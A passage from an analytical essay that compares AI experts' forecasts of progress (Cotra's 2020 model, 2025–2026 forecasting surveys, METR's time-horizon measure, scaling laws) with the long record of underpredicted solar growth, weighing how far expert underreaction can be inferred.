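Cotra's adjustment lowered the five-year figure by a factor of 3.6, and the unadjusted trend was already too low by a factor of 18. The trend was too low because it was based on matching a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy task, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks. This resembles the energy record, where experts underestimated progress and extrapolating the trend would have underestimated it too, though by less. But Cotra had little evidence to react to, and warned in the report that this was the part she had researched least.

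Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised Cotra's model in 2022 for treating algorithmic progress and hardware prices as fixed rates when they were uncertain. As a result, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. A formal range might have given some protection against this error.

It is too early to check the 2052 forecast. When Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, it gave 2030 instead of 2043. The new date is better informed, but it is still a forecast. Cotra had already moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022, partly because GPT models were more impressive than expected.

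### Forecasts for 2025

People who already expected rapid progress have made fairly accurate forecasts of test scores. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's performance by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
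| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The forecasters expected FrontierMath scores to rise twentyfold in a year, to about 40%, and they did. Many of them answered after OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24%, which helped. Still, forecasters who assumed the latest level would continue, as the solar forecasters did, would not have predicted 40%.

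Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were not typical experts. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media account, which probably attract people who think AI is moving fast. The survey shows that well-informed people could predict a year of progress, but not that the profession as a whole would have done so. Still, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so short timelines do not explain the forecasts' accuracy.

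Some of the most bullish forecasters overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of its staff made their worst forecasts on RE-Bench, where they also expected too much progress.

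Test scores may make forecasts look more accurate than they would otherwise, because each benchmark has a maximum score, which limits how far progress can exceed a forecast. Revenue has no such limit. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were probably already at $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the higher starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. These respondents compounded correctly but assumed too low a growth rate. Extrapolating the trend in solar costs would have led to a similar error in the 2010s.

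The forecasters overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts for 2026

The errors have grown since then, even among people who study AI forecasting for a living. The clearest record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

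In late 2025, the panel forecast AI scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one.

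Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. At the time, the highest was about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

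In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks about 14.5 hours long. In March, it fixed an error in its calculations and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Cotra's post about the result, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in Planned Obsolescence, calls the January forecast much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend must decide which years to use, and here that choice changed the answer more than threefold. Cotra starts from 5 hours and gives three versions:

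| Years used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was closer to the slow trend than to the fast ones. Cotra had remembered a rule of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. In hindsight, Cotra thinks the previous year alone would have been a better guide than the previous seven. That was true in this case, but in genome sequencing, extending the fastest few years would have predicted a price of $8 per genome, which was too low.

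The new guess of 100 hours doesn't require another acceleration. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months from 12 hours in early February, it reaches about 100 hours by the end of December. Cotra changed the guess after updating the starting point and becoming more confident in the faster trend.

Even the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to settle much by itself. METR's 95% range is 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no improvement on Opus 4.5, and the high end would already exceed every extrapolation in the table. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four every time. Cotra may well be right that the January forecast would fail, but that judgement came ten months before anyone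 could check it.

In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast a stricter version of the same measure, which requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best model's time horizon at this level was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the best time horizon had risen most of the way to the year-end forecasts.

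The expert panel's median forecast was almost exactly what the long-run trend implied, since 1.5 hours doubling every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts may simply have extended that trend, in which case they made the same error as Cotra, giving too little weight to the recent acceleration. From the level Mythos reached in May, even the slower long-run trend leads to more than 6 hours by the end of the year.

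The same experts did seem to expect a slowdown further ahead. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about one and a quarter doublings, so if that takes three to four years, the doubling time has to lengthen from seven months to around two and a half years or more. Medians for separate questions need not be fully consistent, but this gap is wide. Solar forecasters similarly accepted the latest level of installations but discounted the growth that had produced it. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

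### A Millennium Prize problem

One forecast by the panel has already come true, fourteen years before its deadline. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. At the time, mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with AI solved a second by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

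The median expert gave this event a 60% chance, and it happened. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a coin toss. One success is not enough to count this as an underprediction, because events given a 60% chance should happen about 60% of the time. To show that the experts were too cautious, we would need a large set of events that they rated at 60%, of which well over 60% happened.

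The early date is slightly more informative than the success alone. As an illustration, suppose an expert thought a first success was equally likely in each of 15 years, provided it had not already happened. A 60% chance by 2040 would then require about a 6% chance each year, so a success in roughly the first year would be surprising but not extraordinary.

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. If we again assume the chance is spread evenly over the years, 81% implies about a 10.5% chance in any one year and 30% implies about 2.4%. The early proof was therefore about 4.5 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%, but less than twice as likely as under the median forecast, so it should shift our trust towards the experts who gave higher chances. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved,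 which would make a success in 2026 more surprising for all of them.

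## What does the record outside AI imply about AI experts?

The record outside AI is good evidence that experts can agree for many years on forecasts that a measured trend keeps contradicting. It is much weaker evidence that AI experts underreacted to deep-learning scaling, because that inference depends heavily on which past cases we count, and because AI researchers before 2020 had less of a trend to react to than solar forecasters did.

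### The argument and its advocates

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, gave the argument its best-known title in September 2025 with his post "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a podcast interview about the post, starts from the claim that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three to four months. At that pace, agents would be able to work a full day on their own by 2026 and reach expert-level ability across many fields by 2027. METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this does not mean an AI can work alone for that long.

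The philosopher Will MacAskill argued in 2017 that we were unlikely to be living at an exceptionally important time, partly because technological progress had been steady for a century. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill described having since informally compared that style of reasoning with "gears-level" reasoning, which follows underlying mechanisms and trends. By MacAskill's count, gears-level reasoning was right about the early spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the scaling of AI. MacAskill wishes the test had been more formal, and admits that superforecasters don't share many of the resulting views.

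Piper (2024), in *Predicting AI*, is less sure what the comparison implies about AI. The essay sets Hoekstra's chart of solar projections beside a joke in which a parent extrapolates a baby's growth to a weight of 7.5 trillion pounds. Supporters of scaling accused sceptics of underestimating growth, as the International Energy Agency had done with solar, while sceptics accused supporters of extrapolating too far, like the parent. A companion article on Portside names two prominent experts among the sceptics, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Gary Marcus of New York University. Both expected diminishing returns from larger models.

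As an argument about experts, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts on exponentially improving technologies usually underpredict them.
2. AI was already on such a trend before 2020.
3. AI experts resemble those other experts in whatever way caused the errors.
4. Therefore AI experts' long timelines, which put human-level AI decades away, probably reflected underreaction.

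### Do past cases support a general rule?

Experts usually underpredict the technologies that later succeed, but unbiased experts would too. The two reviews that counted both underpredictions and overpredictions found no general bias toward either.

MacAskill's tally has a similar weakness, since it lists successes and no failures. A full tally in the 1970s would have included a failure, the utilities' extrapolation of electricity demand. Habitual extrapolators don't necessarily do well either. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil, who relies on exponential progress continuing, was right 7% of the time. Luu also faults Kurzweil for interpreting facts too generously, so the score doesn't measure extrapolation alone.

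COVID-19 is a better case than most because forecasters understood the mechanism. Piper recalls newspaper articles from January 2020 that called flu the bigger threat because it had infected more people so far. Anyone who knew roughly how contagious the virus was could see that infections to date were the wrong numbers to compare. Forecasters also knew the upper limit on growth, because a virus can't infect more people than there are. Even so, knowing the mechanism was not enough to predict the course of the pandemic. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes a forecast that overestimated how much lockdowns would make countries' results differ, because it didn't account for how far people would change their behaviour unprompted. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, which credits MacAskill with the COVID-19 comparison, concedes that the case for continued exponential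 growth is less robust for AI.

"Follow the trend" is also ambiguous advice. A century of steady technological progress is a trend, and so is the rapid growth of computation for AI. If computation keeps growing this way for long enough, the steady pace of technological progress may have to change. MacAskill makes this point in defence of gears-level reasoning, but it also means that we can't decide which trend to extend from a record of successful extrapolation alone.

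### Was there a trend to react to?

The clearest exponential trend in AI before 2020 was in an input, the computation used to train leading models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that this computation doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of between one million and seventeen million over ten years.

Forecasting the date of human-level AI from computation also required knowing how much ability the extra computation would add and how much ability was needed. Cotra attempted this in 2020 and got a median of about 2052, only eight years earlier than the date from the 2019 survey of researchers. So a forecaster in 2020 could take the trend into account and still expect a long timeline.

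METR's chart measures ability more directly, but METR introduced it only in March 2025. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the 15 leading models in the series up to late 2025. Only one of them, GPT-2, came out before 2020, and nobody can estimate a growth rate from one point. Researchers had longer records for narrow tasks such as image recognition, but these were a poor guide to when machines would do every job. By contrast, a solar forecaster in 2010 had three decades of module prices and an annual count of installations, the quantity being forecast.

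### From a wrong forecast to an unreasonable one

Long timelines for human-level AI have not yet been proved wrong, because the surveyed date of 2060 is still decades away. The forecasts that have failed were about narrower milestones, such as test scores and particular tasks. It is reasonable to infer that people who were too cautious about these milestones were also too cautious about human-level AI, but the failed forecasts don't prove it.

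Even a clear miss would be weak evidence of underreaction once we know that the technology succeeded. In the earlier example of 100 technologies, unbiased forecasters were too low on about 95% of the ten fastest growers. Suppose forecasters who underreact would be too low on 99% of them. An underprediction would then be only 1.04 times as likely (99/95) from forecasters who underreact as from unbiased ones, so seeing one would raise a 50% probability of underreaction to 51%. How people revise their forecasts is more informative. The 2022 survey is the best evidence that AI researchers underreact, because respondents put milestones further away than in the earlier survey even though AI had been improving, but most of them were not the same people.

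Other forecasters shared the researchers' long timelines. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, where anyone can take part, put the first general AI system in 2062, almost the same date as in the researchers' survey. The questions differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But if both groups were wrong, the habits of AI experts would not explain the other forecasters' error.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a different kind of mistake. From 2012 to 2019, most AI research used supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to predict the right answer. Writers on the economics of AI assumed that later systems would be better versions of the same thing. A forecaster with that assumption could have judged the speed of improvement correctly and still failed to predict chatbots. This explanation fits the 2016 survey better than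 general caution does, since the researchers expected too much from AI in games and too little in language. It doesn't apply to solar forecasts, because a panel in 2025 did the same job as one in 2010.

### How much the reference class matters

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the reference class, meaning the past cases that set our starting estimate. Bayes' rule says

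$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds that AI experts underreacted, judged only from forecasts in other fields. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the actual record of AI forecasts would be if the experts had underreacted than if they had not. For example, if experts who underreact would produce such a record 40% of the time and other experts 10% of the time, the ratio is 4.

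Someone who starts from hand-picked cases such as solar, batteries and early COVID-19 might choose prior odds of 9 to 1. An unselected set of technologies suggests something nearer 1 to 1. For comparison, the table adds a reader who has studied only disappointments such as nuclear power, and a column in which the AI evidence points the other way just as strongly:

| Cases behind the prior | Prior odds | Probability of underreaction, ratio of 4 | Probability of underreaction, ratio of ¼ |
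|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked underpredictions | 9 to 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Unselected technologies | 1 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Hand-picked disappointments | 1 to 9 | 31% | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The same AI evidence leads to a 97%, 80% or 31% probability of underreaction, depending on the starting odds. A person who starts at 9 to 1 would still think underreaction likely after seeing AI evidence that counted four to one against it, so the choice of cases nearly determines that person's conclusion before they see the AI evidence. To reach 97% from even odds, the AI evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 36.

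Even odds of 1 to 1 may be too high, because the reviews behind them counted how often forecasts were too low, and only some of those forecasts were also unreasonable. The likelihood ratio is just as debatable, because many of the AI misses share a cause, the rapid progress of language models. If the ratio is 2 instead of 4, the probability starting from even odds falls to 67%, while the probability starting from 9 to 1 falls only slightly, to 95%.

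One of the four cases on MacAskill's list is AI scaling, so anyone who uses the list to set the prior and then updates on AI forecasts counts the same evidence twice.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are best seen as subjective disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. The table partly supports this. Two people could agree on every fact about AI forecasts and still differ by 66 percentage points because one has solar in mind and the other has nuclear power. But not every choice of cases is equally defensible, because a set assembled without knowing the outcomes is a better guide than either hand-picked list.

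### What one bad record can establish

A more modest argument doesn't need a general rule, only evidence that skilled institutions can repeat a one-sided error for years. One clear case is enough to establish that, regardless of how people chose it. Solar power is such a case, because the International Energy Agency forecast energy demand well, but it and most of its commercial rivals were too low on solar for years. Expert consensus alone is therefore weak evidence against a measured trend.

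A forecast of a slowdown is informative only if the forecaster would have made a different forecast if no slowdown were coming. If an agency projects flat installations every year regardless of what the industry is doing, its latest projection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Experts who give a specific reason deserve more attention. In October 2025, for example, the agency forecast that solar additions would fall in 2026, citing the new Chinese auctions, and was about right.

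Piper recommends studying the details, as one would study how factories make solar panels, instead of exchanging charts. The energy record gives some reason to doubt this advice. The teams that built the integrated assessment models did study the details, yet their cost projections were less accurate than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Piper even says the agency would have done better to draw such a line. Details helped most in genome sequencing, where specialists had seen prototypes of machines too new to appear in the cost record.

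The modest argument applies in both directions. A consensus that a trend will continue can be just as wrong, as utilities discovered in the 1970s.

The record of underprediction also applies only to quantities that someone has measured. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes METR's seven-month doubling time to mean that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. But METR measured time horizons mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks that people pay for. A forecaster could therefore accept METR's trend and still doubt that human-level AI is close.

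### Do trends continue?

Sceptics reply that every exponential trend ends. Ge and colleagues, for example, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had rejected such curves because, until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Their fitted S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can hardly be above four and a half hours. Seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had published an estimate of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The ceiling is probably low partly because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon rather than in its logarithm. On that measure, a ten-minute error on a two-hour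 model matters far more than a tenfold error on an early model, so the years of exponential growth have little effect on the fit. They did not present the curve as a forecast, though, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

Their second model is more interesting. It treats AI's ability as the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. In a simplified version with k technologies, whose inflection points are a time α apart, ability at time x is

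$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

where σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each technology grows exponentially until its inflection point and then levels off. The growth rate of the whole is therefore roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet reached theirs. When the last one does, progress stops unless somebody invents another.

In this version, growth can only slow down, but *METR Time Horizons* finds that it sped up, from about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year. Ge and colleagues fitted a different version to the data, in which growth can speed up because there is a separate boost for models trained to reason step by step. They place the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

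Defenders of the trend accept much of this but reply that new drivers have often replaced exhausted ones. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The recent gaps of seven, five and two years favour the defenders. But the gap before them was 43 years, so a replacement can take decades to arrive. The list also leaves out the ideas that failed. In aviation, successive kinds of engine kept raising the speed record until nobody thought the next one was worth building.

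Some sceptics have since conceded the point about timing. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked arguments from straight lines on graphs in 2025, but a note added in 2026 reads, "It looks like I was wrong!" Others maintain that the charts can't settle the question. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that fast-growing revenue doesn't prove general intelligence, since narrow AI can make a lot of money too.

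A prediction that identifies what is driving a trend and what limits that driver is more useful than either slogan. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Developers can quickly multiply this spending while it is a small part of their budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

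METR's chart may not show whether this has happened. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and Claude Mythos was the first model to reach this range, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The chart therefore became unreliable just before reasoning begins to level off in Ge and colleagues' second model.

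For anyone who knows nothing about a trend's causes, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default: expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is

$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

If we date the AI trend from 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance is 11% if we start from the growth of computation in 2010, and 50% if we start from the faster growth since 2024.

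In 2010 solar modules had been getting cheaper for about 30 years, so the same rule would have given the trend a 75% chance of lasting another ten. In 2016 the growth in computation for AI was about six years old, which would have given it a 38% chance of lasting another ten. The rule is crude, but it implies that it was reasonable for an AI researcher to doubt in 2016 that AI's trend would last, and unreasonable for an energy modeller to doubt in 2010 that solar's would.

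## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Solar forecasters had to extend a curve that other people had measured for decades. Before 2020, AI forecasters had no such curve for general ability, so their long timelines are easier to defend than flat solar projections. This defence is weaker for forecasts made in 2022, and it doesn't excuse misses on particular tests. Solar also has a history of hype, so hype doesn't distinguish the two cases.

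### Gigawatts and human hours

Organisations count solar capacity differently, but their totals for 2025 range only from 510 to 664 GW, a factor of 1.3. Under each method, 20 GW is twice as much capacity as 10 GW.

AI ability has no agreed unit. METR's time horizon comes closest, because it converts test results into hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results:

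$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, σ is an S-curve that equals one half at zero, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h therefore has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is just over one hour.

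METR found that, on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length.

These hours are imprecise. In a March post about its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that one person's time falls within a factor of three of a task's true length about 80% of the time. Excluding public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The horizon also falls, to 9 hours, if METR edits the data so that the model succeeds at every task under 15 minutes. This happens even though the edited results are strictly better, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% sooner.

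*how to game the metr plot* adds that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' time horizons fell in 2025. A developer that trained on similar problems, even by accident, could have changed the result.

METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but allowing for it changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it shifts a forecast by only about eight months.

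The recent growth rate is less certain than the long-run one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when it enlarged its set of tasks in January (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and time horizons would be growing faster than measured.

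### One set of results, two curves

Even perfect data would leave a problem about scale. In a version of METR's model where every AI shares the same β, the log-odds of success are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where α is the AI's ability. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so h = 2^(α/β). If α rises by the same amount every year, ability follows a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. Both curves describe the same successes and failures.

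The choice of curve affects how impressive recent progress looks. The step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) was larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.5 when measured by α.

The scale also affects which curve fits best. METR's exponential trend accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, yet when Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, their S-curve had about a twelfth of the exponential's mean squared error. (They caution that the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.)

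In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. They object to treating equal multiples as equal amounts of progress, but don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

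Defenders of METR's scale can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, which gives hours a practical meaning that α lacks, but this holds only if time horizons measured on test tasks carry over to paid work. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

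A constant gap would only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or just under three years at seven months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the growth rate itself doesn't carry over to real work, but four months of data from one company is too little to tell.

METR has since tried to test less tidy work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; summarised in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

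General AI ability has no unit of measurement, which weakens the claim that experts underreacted to its growth. Two people can accept every test result and still disagree about whether progress is exponential. But experts can forecast scores on particular mathematics tests without a general unit, and their forecasts in 2022 were also too low.

### What could people extrapolate before 2020?

The longest relevant record was the price of computing. In the 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended that trend and concluded that affordable machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. His hardware forecast rested on decades of data, as solar forecasts did, but to get from hardware to intelligence he assumed that sufficiently powerful machines would soon get suitable software.

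Deep learning had a much shorter record. The clearest early evidence came from Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained neural networks on progressively larger datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each case the error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data m:

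$$\varepsilon(m) \propto m^{\beta_g}$$

The exponent ranged from about −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times as much data reduced the error by 15% in the slowest case and 55% in the fastest. A forecaster could use this relationship to predict how much a speech recogniser would improve, but it did not connect a lower error in speech recognition with the ability to do a person's job.

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. This was the AI trend that most resembled solar's, but extending it would have overestimated later growth. Another seven years at that rate would have multiplied computation by about 27 million. Researchers later found that computation doubled every five to six months over 2010–2024, which gives a factor of about 40,000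 in seven years.

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, offered the first real hint of a link between a model's size and its general ability. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, yet it could attempt translation, summaries and questions, and larger versions generally did better. The results were still poor. On one set of factual questions, the largest version answered 4.1% correctly and the smallest no more than 1%. These scores left room for both enthusiasm about the fourfold improvement and scepticism about a model that got 96% of the answers wrong.

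Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly with the computation C spent on training:

$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and using a million times as much halves it. The trends were unusually regular, holding across as many as seven orders of magnitude. But Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful language tasks. A few months later, GPT-3 provided much stronger evidence that it would.

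Before 2020, nobody had measured the relationship between computation and general ability. Researchers answering the 2016 and 2019 surveys could still have given more weight to the hints they had, but they had nothing like solar's price record. The lack of such a record is the strongest reason to reject the comparison for early forecasts.

Lack of evidence is a much weaker defence of the 2022 survey. By then respondents had seen the scaling laws, GPT-3 and two more years of improving models, yet their median date for human-level AI was still 2060. Some researchers probably had other good reasons for keeping a late date.

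The term "AI experts" also covers different groups. The people who discovered these trends were AI experts, and several went on to build larger models because of them. Only the typical surveyed researcher, who may never have trained a large model, can be said to have underreacted.

### Which level counts as arrival?

A solar forecast predicts a quantity that people can later measure. Even a threshold question, such as when solar power will cost less than coal power, only requires comparing two prices. Forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, also requires guessing how high a measured trend must rise before such a system exists.

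METR uses one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. Its original extrapolation put a 50% horizon of that length in 2030. Other thresholds are just as defensible, and the table extends two trends to three of them, starting from 16 hours in May 2026:

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | June 2027 |
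| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2030 | September 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | May 2032 | October 2029 |

The highest threshold is 120 times the lowest, but the slower trend reaches it only four years later. If exponential growth continues, people who disagree enormously about the threshold should still give fairly similar dates. This counts against anyone who accepts the trend and expects it to continue, but defends a date of 2060 by setting a high threshold.

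There is less reason to be confident that any of these thresholds means AGI. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people. It isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. *METR Time Horizons* also raises the possibility that models will reach the top of today's benchmarks without being AGI.

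An AI that could do everything people can, given enough time, would have an infinite time horizon. A curve that doubles at regular intervals never reaches infinity, so growth in time horizons would eventually have to speed up. Solar forecasters never faced this problem, because nobody expects infinite solar capacity. METR points out that one well-known timelines model is highly sensitive to how much this growth speeds up. Changing a single parameter moves the model's forecast for the first AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

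Before 2020, forecasters had to choose the threshold in units of computation, where the uncertainty was far greater. Cotra's biological anchors differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computation that Cotra expected, a ten-order-of-magnitude increase takes 18 years, so two people who agreed on how fast AI was improving could still give dates about two decades apart.

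A late forecast for AGI is weaker evidence that experts underpredict progress, because the forecaster may have a more demanding definition of AGI in mind. That explanation doesn't apply when the question fixed the threshold in advance. For example, an Olympiad gold medal means the same thing to everyone, and superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning one by 2025.

### Official scenarios and quick surveys

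The *World Energy Outlook* held government policy fixed, ran its assumptions through a large model and appeared every year. Survey organisers asked AI researchers when they expected something to happen. The researchers had no official model, no rule about policy and no duty to publish.

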